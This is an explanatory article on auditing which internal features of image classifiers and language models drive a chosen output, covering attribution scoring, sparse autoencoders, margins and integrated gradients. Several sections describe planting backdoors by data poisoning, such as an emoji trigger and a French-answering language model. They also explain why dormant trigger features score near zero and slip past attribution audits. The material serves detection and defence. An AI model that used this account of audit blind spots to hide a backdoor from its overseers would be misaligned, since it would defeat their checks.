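# Auditing which internal features drive a chosen output of a neural network

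## What the audit does and the terms it uses

A class-conditional audit, or targeted audit, inspects only the internal features of a neural network that contribute most to one chosen output. The output can be a class label in an image classifier or a behaviour of a language model, such as giving harmful advice. The auditor ranks the features by how much each contributes to that output, then checks the top of the list for anything that should not be there.

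Photographs of band-aids often show fingers too, so a classifier can rely partly on the fingers to recognize a band-aid. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such reliance in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They took a network with 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, listed the five that added most to the "band aid" score, and showed crowd workers the images on which each of the five was most active. The workers judged that the features ranked first and fourth were responding to something other than the band-aid. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the parts of the images where these features were active, mild enough that the content was still easy to see. The accuracy of a second, ordinary classifier on 65 band-aid photographs fell by 41.5 percentage points for one feature and 43.1 for the other. The noisy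 regions had soft edges and may have overlapped the band-aid, so the drop measures reliance on those parts of the picture, not on fingers alone.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network learns to label a picture or continue a sentence through training, not from rules that a person wrote. Training adjusts billions of internal connections, called weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the result is a web too dense for a person to decipher. The network computes in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron uses the weights to compute one number, its activation on the given input, from the numbers in the layer before it. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible output, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has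 one per token, a word or piece of a word that could come next. Auditors often use a logit margin, the logit of one output minus the logit of a rival, because the subtraction cancels whatever raises both scores equally.

A feature is a unit or direction inside the network whose activity an auditor can measure. The simplest kind is a single neuron, while a direction is a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that 50 randomly sampled neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at the AI company Anthropic, typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts.

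The usual remedy in language models is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises rebuilding errors and the total size of the numbers in the list. The size penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Each entry is a feature (also called a latent) with its own direction, and many have a recognisable theme, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token.

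An audit based on SAE features can list only the features in the SAE's dictionary, which is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. An audit that finds nothing concerning therefore doesn't rule out a cause outside the dictionary.

### The steps

The same procedure serves for image classifiers and language models, with different tools at each step.

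1. Choose the output. This is a single class, or a behaviour defined closely enough that a grader can tell whether a given answer shows it.
2. Choose the examples. A feature contributes on particular inputs, so the auditor needs a set of inputs on which to measure it. Singla and Feizi ranked features on the training images that their network labelled "band aid". Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used prompts to which a language model at OpenAI sometimes gave a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one.
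3. Score the features. The score is an attribution, an estimate of how much a feature's activity contributed to the output on those examples.
4. Read the top ones. The auditor looks at the inputs on which each feature is most active and judges whether their common element belongs to the output. Singla and Feizi took five features per class. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took 100, from an SAE of a size they put at typically 2 million.
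5. Test them. The auditor can disturb the matching part of the input, as with the band-aids, or intervene inside the network. Ablation removes a feature's activity, or sets it to a baseline value, to see what changes. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears.
6. Report the result together with the choices behind it: the output, the examples, the scoring rule and the number of features read. A different choice at any of these points can produce a different list.

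Scoring and testing are separate steps because of the computation testing requires. Ablation measures a feature's effect more directly, but it takes a separate run of the network for every feature at every position in the text. Attribution replaces those runs with a linear approximation. In the case studies where Templeton and colleagues computed both, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8, which is high enough for attribution to produce a useful shortlist, though it can still misjudge individual features.

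One of those case studies also shows why the auditor does not just read the most active features. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and scored features by their effect on the margin between "Sacramento", the right answer, and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the intermediate steps a person would expect. Ranked by activation, the Lakers feature came 70th and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. When the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature had little effect, which indicates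 that the ranking depended on the output and not just the topic. Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the top features reflected little more than the wording of the input or the answer itself.

### Why the auditor filters by output

The main reason is the number of features. A classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has more than two million pairs of feature and class. A person would have to judge each pair separately, because the same feature can belong to one class but not another, as water is part of a lakeshore but not of a duck. Reading only the top five features for each class reduces this to 5,000 judgements. Templeton and colleagues say their SAEs have too many features to inspect exhaustively. However, features below the cut-off go unread, and auditing one output leaves the others unexamined.

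An untargeted survey of all features shows what the network represents, rather than which features drive a particular output. Templeton and colleagues did a partial survey of this kind and found features for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, among many others. They warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A targeted audit starts from something the model actually outputs and works back to the features that contributed, so its findings are easier to connect to the model's behavior.

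The audit also differs from a heatmap over the input, often called a saliency map, which colours each pixel of a picture by its influence on the score. If a band-aid is wrapped around a finger and the heatmap colours both, the auditor cannot tell from it which of them raised the score. A heatmap also covers one picture at a time, whereas an internal feature is the same feature in every input. Dupre la Tour and Mossing can therefore average a feature's attribution over many tokens and prompts, which reduces the noise from any particular choice of example. Within an audit, auditors still draw heatmaps for single features to see what each one responds to.

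Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from saliency maps. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied the share of captions that were wrong, and trained a network on each version of the dataset. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study tested two kinds of saliency map from that period.

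### Origins in concept testing and activation atlases

The same paper introduced an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a whole class is to a concept that the user supplies. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures and feeds both to the network. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v. For each zebra photograph x, the sensitivity to stripes is

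S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h for the "zebra" logit computed from them. S(x) is positive if a small push of the activations in the striped direction would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. It counts signs only, so a weak influence weighs as much as a strong one.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two classifiers widely used at the time, they found, as expected, that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". They also found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron" and that arms mattered for "dumbbell". The dumbbell test used only 30 pictures per concept.

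Like the targeted audit, TCAV examines one chosen class and uses internal activations. But a TCAV user names a concept and then measures it, while an auditor first gets a ranked list and then works out what its entries are. Singla and Feizi object to methods that require people to guess the possible failures in advance, because the network may depend on something nobody thought of.

To build an activation atlas, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran one million ImageNet photographs through a classifier called InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and generated for each cell an image that would produce its average activations. They also estimated how much each cell contributed to each class. If the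 cells that contribute little to "fireboat" are faded out, the remaining cells show windows, cranes and water. A view that keeps only the cells that favour "snorkel" above every other class can omit cells that show fish, because they may raise the snorkel score but favour another class more.

Carter and colleagues compared two such class views and noticed, among the activations that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball could make the model mistake a grey whale for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They then tested ten patches found by such comparisons on 1,000 photographs each, and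 the patches produced the intended wrong label in about 2 of 5 cases. This is solid evidence that a person can find a real weakness by looking at a class view, but the researchers tested only one model and report that many comparisons reveal no such patch.

### Shortcuts and backdoors

Auditors mostly look for two kinds of problem. One begins with a spurious feature, which tends to occur with a class without being part of it. Singla and Feizi at first told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the label, but workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers then changed the test to whether the feature is part of the object.

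A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature to produce an output. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its examples include a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow stands elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

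A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In contests, it is often called a trojan. The target class is the output that the trigger forces, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce it. Attackers commonly plant backdoors by poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines broadly as an attack during the training stage. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted one by adding a smiley emoji to 1 in every 3,000 training images and relabelling those images "bullfrog". The trained network then classified 95.8% of test images as bullfrogs when the emoji was added. It had twelve planted backdoors in all, and its accuracy on clean images had fallen by only 2.9 percentage points.

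Attribution depends on a feature's activity as well as its potential effect, so an audit can miss a feature that is inactive on the images it examines. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a grass feature is active on ordinary examples of the class and can have a high attribution. A feature that responds to the emoji is inactive on clean photographs of bullfrogs, so it scores close to zero and drops out of the shortlist, however strongly it would force the label if it were active. Casper and colleagues state the general rule that methods based on a dataset cannot discover a backdoor unless the dataset already contains the trigger.

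The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A shortcut can also be missing from the sample, for example if the auditor has no scans from the hospital with the metal token. Some of the backdoors that Casper and colleagues planted are triggered by everyday objects, such as a fork that makes the network classify any picture as a cicada, and an ordinary set of photographs may well include a fork. If the examples contain no trigger, the auditor has to find another way to activate the hidden feature, for instance by constructing inputs from scratch that push the network towards the suspected target class.

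## Choosing the output and scoring each feature's contribution

In the last layer of an image classifier, an auditor can compute each feature's contribution to a class exactly. The network obtains the logit of a class by multiplying each activation in its last hidden layer by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

logit = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₙwₙ + b

where rⱼ is the activation of feature j, wⱼ is its output weight for that class, and b is a constant. Each product is one feature's share of the logit, so the attribution of feature j is rⱼwⱼ. Singla and Feizi ranked neurons this way, using each neuron's average activation over the images that the network assigned to the class.

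In this invented example of the ranking, a classifier has four features with a positive weight for the class "heron". The table lists each feature's average activation on ordinary photographs of herons.

| Feature | Activation | Output weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Reeds | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Green tint | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Yellow sticker | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The green tint feature is the most active but adds little to the score. The yellow sticker feature has the largest weight, but the sticker is a backdoor trigger that appears in none of these photographs. The beak feature has the highest attribution, followed by the reeds feature. Since reeds are not part of a heron, the auditor would note them as a possible shortcut.

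The sticker feature scores zero because its weight is multiplied by an activation of zero. If an attacker adds the sticker to a photograph and the feature's activation rises to 3, its attribution becomes 15, nearly twice that of the other three features combined. Attribution therefore identifies the features that drove the output on the chosen examples, whereas weights identify features that could drive it. Deeper in a network, no single weight links a feature to the output, so the weight is replaced by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the feature's activation changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features that would steer a model towards an answer, and attribution for finding the features that caused an answer the model gave.

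### The output: logit, margin or log-probability

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged (*Every Component Is a Lookup*, 2026). A feature that raises the heron logit may raise all the others just as much, in which case it does not change the probability of "heron". The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the average logit from the heron logit, or by subtracting the logit of one rival to get a logit margin.

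The choice can reorder the list. Suppose the rival is "crane", with output weights of 0.9 for the beak, 0.1 for the reeds, 0.1 for the green tint and 0 for the sticker. A feature's contribution to the margin is its activation times the difference between its two weights. The reeds now come first, with a score of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, while the beak scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. A long beak helps distinguish a heron from a sparrow but hardly from a crane. The result also depends on which rival the auditor picks. If the crane weight for reeds were also 0.5, the reeds would score zero, and a shortcut common to both classes would drop off the list. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same property, that a logit difference is insensitive to anything that affects all the chosen logits.

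A third option is the log-probability of the output:

log P(y) = logit(y) − log(sum of exp(logit) over all outputs)

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) derives that subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the normalizing term and leaves the logit margin. A single log-probability compares an output with all its rivals at once, so the auditor need not choose one. However, its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the output, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives this factor for the related problem of tracing outputs back to training data. The factor is the same for every feature on a given example, so it does not change their ranking there. It does affect averages over examples, because an example with p = 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with p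 = 0.5. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), does not contain this factor.

The plain probability is harder to use because equal changes in the logits can produce very unequal changes in probability. The practical guide gives an example from a mid-sized version of GPT-2, in which a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that probability can miss components that work against an output. If the output is already very unlikely, such a component can barely lower its probability further.

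These differences are large in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their influence on one generated token. The ranking for the logit correlated at only 0.57 with the ranking for the log-probability and 0.62 with the ranking for the probability (1 would mean the same order). The study ranked input tokens rather than internal features, but scores for internal features depend on the same output gradients.

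No choice of output is best in every case. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared three objectives for learning which parts of a language model matter, and the logit difference generally did best. In image classifiers, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that scoring pixels by the class probability beat scoring them by the raw logit in all nine combinations of dataset and network. The two results are compatible because the second study compared probability with a single logit, not with a logit difference. For a classifier, a sensible default is to compute both the chosen class's logit and the difference between it and the logit of the most likely other class, then look closely at any feature that ranks high on either.

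A behaviour such as giving harmful advice extends over many tokens, so no single logit captures it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the log-probability of a whole completion, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Scoring only the start of the answer takes less compute. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for a model with a backdoor that makes it answer in French, scoring features by a French-versus-English logit difference on the first two tokens of a French continuation. This works when the first tokens reveal the behaviour, as they do when the language changes, but it would work less well for bad advice that begins like good advice.

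The auditor must also decide how to handle negative scores. A feature that lowers the chosen output gets a negative score, so a list of the largest positive scores leaves it out. *LLM Forensics* therefore ranks features by the absolute size of their scores. Some methods miss such features before the ranking step. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its method, which works back from a single logit, misses components that suppress an output.

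### The examples: one class, pairs or a second model

For an image class, the simplest set of examples is every image that the network assigns to it. Selecting by the network's label rather than the true one keeps in the set any images wrongly assigned to the class. An empty bed of reeds that the network labels a heron, for example, is evidence about what drives that label. An earlier method selected features by their link to errors. Singla and Feizi did not, because a network can classify every image correctly with the help of a spurious feature, and that feature would then show little connection with the errors.

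Averaging over the set reduces noise but hides rare causes. If one heron photograph in a hundred contained the yellow sticker, the sticker's average attribution would be 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15, well below the green tint's 1.0. An auditor with enough computing power can also list each feature's highest score on any single image. Averaging can also cancel scores of opposite sign, so a feature that adds 3 on half the images and subtracts 3 on the rest averages zero.

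Auditors of language models often compare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, so that whatever the inputs share contributes little to the comparison. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) paired inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and scored each feature by its effect on the choice between "is" and "are". When all the sentences followed one template, they averaged each feature's scores across sentences separately at each position. For varied texts, they first summed a feature's scores over all positions in each text and then averaged across texts.

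Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead kept the prompt fixed and paired two completions, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without it. They advise using completions the model itself produced. A completion written by a person or another model may have causes that never operate in the model under audit. For reward models, which score answers during training, the preference data already contains suitable pairs. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyses these models, uses the preferred and rejected answers from that data.

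A third design runs the same inputs through a reference model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, took a clean and a poisoned language model and gave each of them clean inputs and inputs with the trigger. For each of the four combinations they computed the margin g, the logit of the attacker's target label minus the logit of the correct label. They then split the total shift in the margin into three parts:

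- The trigger effect is the change in g when the trigger is added to the clean model's input.
- The weight effect is the change in g when the poisoned model replaces the clean one on clean inputs.
- The interaction is whatever remains, which appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present.

In an invented example, the margin is −6 for the clean model on clean inputs, −5.5 for the clean model with the trigger, −5 for the poisoned model on clean inputs, and 14 for the poisoned model with the trigger. The total shift is 20, of which the trigger alone accounts for 0.5, the change in weights alone for 1, and their interaction for 18.5. Zeng and colleagues then ranked features by how much their attribution changed, in either direction, between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model with the trigger. This design separates the backdoor from the ordinary effects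 of fine-tuning, but the auditor needs a clean model, the trigger and the target label, so it can only explain a backdoor that is already known.

### The features: neurons, components and dictionaries

Last-layer neurons take the least computation to score, because one run per image gives all their activations. Each neuron's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly, with no remainder, but it is difficult to tell what a neuron represents. Singla and Feizi used a robust network, trained on images altered to cause errors, because its neurons more often match things a person can see. Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images, and organisations usually use standard ones, so a feature found in a robust network is a hypothesis about the standard network and needs to be tested there. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss signals with no specific location in the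 image, such as gender or race, because their heatmaps cannot show them.

Principal components are combinations of the same neurons, so one component can capture a theme that the network spreads over many of them. For one class, the components are the perpendicular directions along which the last-layer activations vary most across its images. The logit still divides exactly into one contribution per component. If v is a unit vector along a component, r the list of activations and w the list of output weights, that component contributes (r · v)(w · v). *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used class-wise components and found eucalyptus for "koala" and twigs for "indigo bunting", a small blue songbird, neither of which an earlier single-neuron method had reported. The method takes little extra computation, but a theme that barely varies within the class will not stand out. If every heron photograph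 contained about the same amount of reeds, the reeds would hardly affect the components.

Both kinds of feature come from the last layer, so they show what reaches the output but not how the network arrived at it. In a language model, the auditor usually wants to look at a middle layer, where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and Marks and colleagues name it as the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models, although an auditor can reuse a published SAE for the model if one exists. SAEs also don't capture everything in the activations. Those that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small research model, failed to account for 1% to 15% of the variance.

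Marks and colleagues deal with this by scoring the SAE's error, the difference between the true activations and the rebuilt ones, as if it were one more feature. If the error has a high attribution, part of the cause lies outside the dictionary. This happened often enough to matter, since removing the errors from the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, severely reduced the model's performance. An audit report should therefore list the error's share of the total attribution with the features.

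A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) approximates part of the network's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one layer. The CLT computes sparse features from the input to a layer's MLP, the block that processes each position separately. It uses these features to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. The connections between features are fixed weights, so an auditor can trace a path from an early feature to a late one without choosing any examples.

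Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained CLTs on image models and found that these weights mislead when used alone, because two features can have a strong connection and almost never be active together. They multiplied each weight by the share of inputs on which both features were active. To compare the rankings, they set the top ten features for a class to their average values and measured accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes. In CLIP, a model trained on images with text, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 with the combined score, but only to 0.48 with the weights alone and 0.50 with joint activity alone. The gap was smaller in DINO, a model trained on images without labels, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.62 with the combined score and to 0.67 with the weights. As in the heron example, a large weight matters only when something activates the feature. However,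 CLTs mainly capture the MLPs and reflect attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, only indirectly.

### From exact ablation to a one-pass estimate

For a feature in the middle of a network, the direct way to measure a contribution is to remove it and run the rest of the network again. Let a be the activations at one token and d the feature's direction, with length 1. The feature's activity is then s = a · d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replace s with its average s̄ over a large range of prompts, a procedure called mean ablation, and record the change in the loss L, the negative log-probability of the completion:

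ΔL = L(s̄) − L(s)

If ΔL is positive, the completion becomes less likely when the feature's activity is replaced with the baseline, so the feature was supporting it. Zero is a simple baseline, but *reward-lens* notes that it can push activations outside the network's normal range, so some of the measured change may come from giving the later layers unusual input. Marks and colleagues use the feature's activity on the other input when they have a pair of inputs, and zero when they have only one.

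To avoid a separate run for every feature, auditors usually turn to attribution patching, which treats the loss as a straight line near its current value. The slope of L in the feature's direction is g · d, where g is the gradient of L with respect to the activations. Ablation would change the feature's activity by s̄ − s, which equals −(a − ā) · d, where ā is the average of the activations. Multiplying the slope by the change gives the Taylor estimate:

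ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

One forward pass gives a, and one backward pass, from the output towards the input, gives g for all tokens. Computing each feature's score then takes only two dot products. The score is high when raising the feature would make the completion more likely and the feature is more active than usual.

To compare a bad completion C with an acceptable completion C′ of the same prompt, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract one score from the other. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same in both cases and only the gradients differ:

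difference = −((g_C − g_C′) · d)((a − ā) · d)

This score estimates how much ablating a feature would lower the log-probability of C relative to C′, so it is equivalent to a logit margin for whole completions. A feature that raises the log-probability of both completions by the same amount scores zero. The researchers average the difference over all prompt tokens and many pairs. In their tests, the resulting list contained more features that could steer the behaviour than a list ranked by activation differences between two models.

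The simpler scores are special cases of the same formula. If every step between a feature and the output is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and the estimate is exact. With a baseline of zero and the logit as the output, it becomes activation times output weight. Zeng and colleagues use a version for SAE features:

attribution = z (d · m)

where z is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and m is the logit-margin direction, the output weights of the target label minus those of the correct label. The dot product measures how directly the feature pushes the output from one label to the other. This takes no backward pass at all, but it counts only the direct path to the output. A feature that acts by activating something in a later layer can score close to zero.

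TCAV, Kim and colleagues' concept test, uses the slope without the activation. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes the TCAV score as the prevalence of positive derivatives. In the heron classifier, the derivative along each feature is its output weight, which is positive on every image. All four features would therefore get the maximum score of 1, including the sticker, which is never active, and the green tint, which hardly matters. The concept direction can also be wrong, because concept vectors from a commonly used type of classifier can pick up noise and produce arbitrary TCAV scores, according to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). In a controlled test on pictures of birds, wings appeared to count against the class in one network when they counted for it.

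Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the Taylor estimate with real ablations in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the estimate gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the output varies with the feature's activation across ordinary prompts, gave the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases. This was partly because the probe used only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features were never active, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Even so, a feature's correlation with an output is a poor guide to whether it drives that output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely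 changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

The estimate is local, so it is less reliable for larger changes. When Guo and colleagues steered the models by small amounts, the estimate matched the real effect almost exactly. At a step the size of the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that step, the error was more than half the size of the estimate in most cases.

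### Why dormant features score zero

The factor (a − ā) · d in the Taylor estimate explains why a dormant backdoor feature goes unnoticed. Its activity on clean inputs and its average activity are both about zero, so its score is about zero whatever the gradient. Under a mean baseline, an ordinary feature that is active on most prompts but silent on this one has a negative factor, so it gets a score for its absence. The formula of Dupre la Tour and Mossing also measures activity by projecting the activations onto the feature's direction, without applying the SAE's own rule for which features count as active. Because the directions in a large dictionary overlap, an inactive feature can get a little attribution from other features.

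Removing a feature during a test can also activate features that were inactive. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position, such as 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. Many features sit just below the cut-off. When Li removed one feature, the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the SAEs. The standard first-order graph of connections between features assigns no change to features that were inactive beforehand, so it misses any that become active. For one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, the typical error in the graph's predictions was 74% of the size of the true change. Recalculating which features were above the cut-off reduced the error to 12%.

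However, the version that predicted the features better was less accurate than the standard graph when Li used both to predict how the model would choose between verb forms. Putting the features that crossed the cut-off back into the model moved its activations further than the real intervention did. Much of this switching may therefore come from the SAE's cut-off rather than the network, so measuring the output directly is a safer test for an auditor than predicting which other features will become active.

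### Saturation and integrated gradients

The straight-line assumption fails badly when the output has levelled off, a condition called saturation. Take a logistic unit, which maps an input x to 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a number between 0 and 1. Its output is 0.998 at x = 6 and 0.5 at x = 0, so removing the input lowers the output by about 0.50. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the Taylor estimate is 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015, which is about 34 times too small. A feature that fully determines an output can therefore rank low because the output is saturated. *AtP* (2024) describes saturation as one of two main failure modes of attribution patching. The other is cancellation, where a feature's positive and negative effects along different paths nearly offset each other, so a small error in either one distorts the total.

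Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a still simpler case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is exactly zero, although the input is the only reason that the output isn't zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

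IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output, i picks out one input or feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, the auditor computes the gradient at several points on the way and takes the average. For the logistic unit, the slopes at 1, 3 and 5 are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Their average is 0.083, and 6 × 0.083 gives 0.497, almost exactly the true change. Three points are enough here because the curve is smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 for whole networks.

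The method also satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. If they do not, the auditor has used too few points. Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit differently. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and these rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. Another method that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss gives each input half, and they call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image, so that the attributions describe the whole output.

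Marks and colleagues applied integrated gradients to SAE features, using ten points per feature. They had found that the one-pass estimate was accurate in most of the network but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients improved it considerably. Features in the same layer can share a run, but features that affect one another cannot, so the computation required grows with both the number of points and the depth of the network. An alternative, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this method needs only one backward pass.

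In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the one-pass estimate with exact patching in language models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly for attention heads, the units that move information between positions. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and the task. Most of the error came from nonlinearity in the later layers rather than in the component itself, so an auditor cannot spot an unreliable score from the feature alone.

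The correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes. It takes one more backward pass, and dividing the path into several steps improves it further. With five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 20% to 3.5% on a task where the model must choose the correct name from two, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. Computing integrated gradients for each head separately would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task at that scale.

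A single corrected step is not enough when the output is fully saturated. For the logistic unit at 6, the second term raises the estimate from 0.015 to only 0.059, against a true value of 0.50. But a large second term is a sign that the estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang divide this term by the first estimate to get a reliability score and treat anything above 0.3 as suspect; here the ratio is about 3. In tests on Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of those were that far off.

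The auditor can score every feature with a one-pass estimate, then use extra computation to correct the doubtful scores. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect, but the one-pass estimate ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th, so an auditor checking only the top 20 would no longer miss it.

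## Reading the selected features and testing whether they cause the output

The ranking gives the auditor a list of numbered features to name, usually by looking at the inputs on which each is most active. If the top photographs for a feature show different birds but all contain reeds, "reeds" is a reasonable first guess. A heatmap over each photograph narrows the guess by showing where the feature is active. For text, the auditor highlights the tokens on which the feature is most active.

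An auditor can also alter an image in small steps that raise the feature's activation, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. However, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that such synthetic images can be unrealistic or misleading, and they use real photographs to identify features.

These methods describe what activates a feature. In a language model, the auditor can also check which tokens the feature makes more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights to score every token, then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records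 which tokens' logits change most. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business competition, so someone who read only its top examples would probably have called it a business feature, but the tokens it promoted were about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

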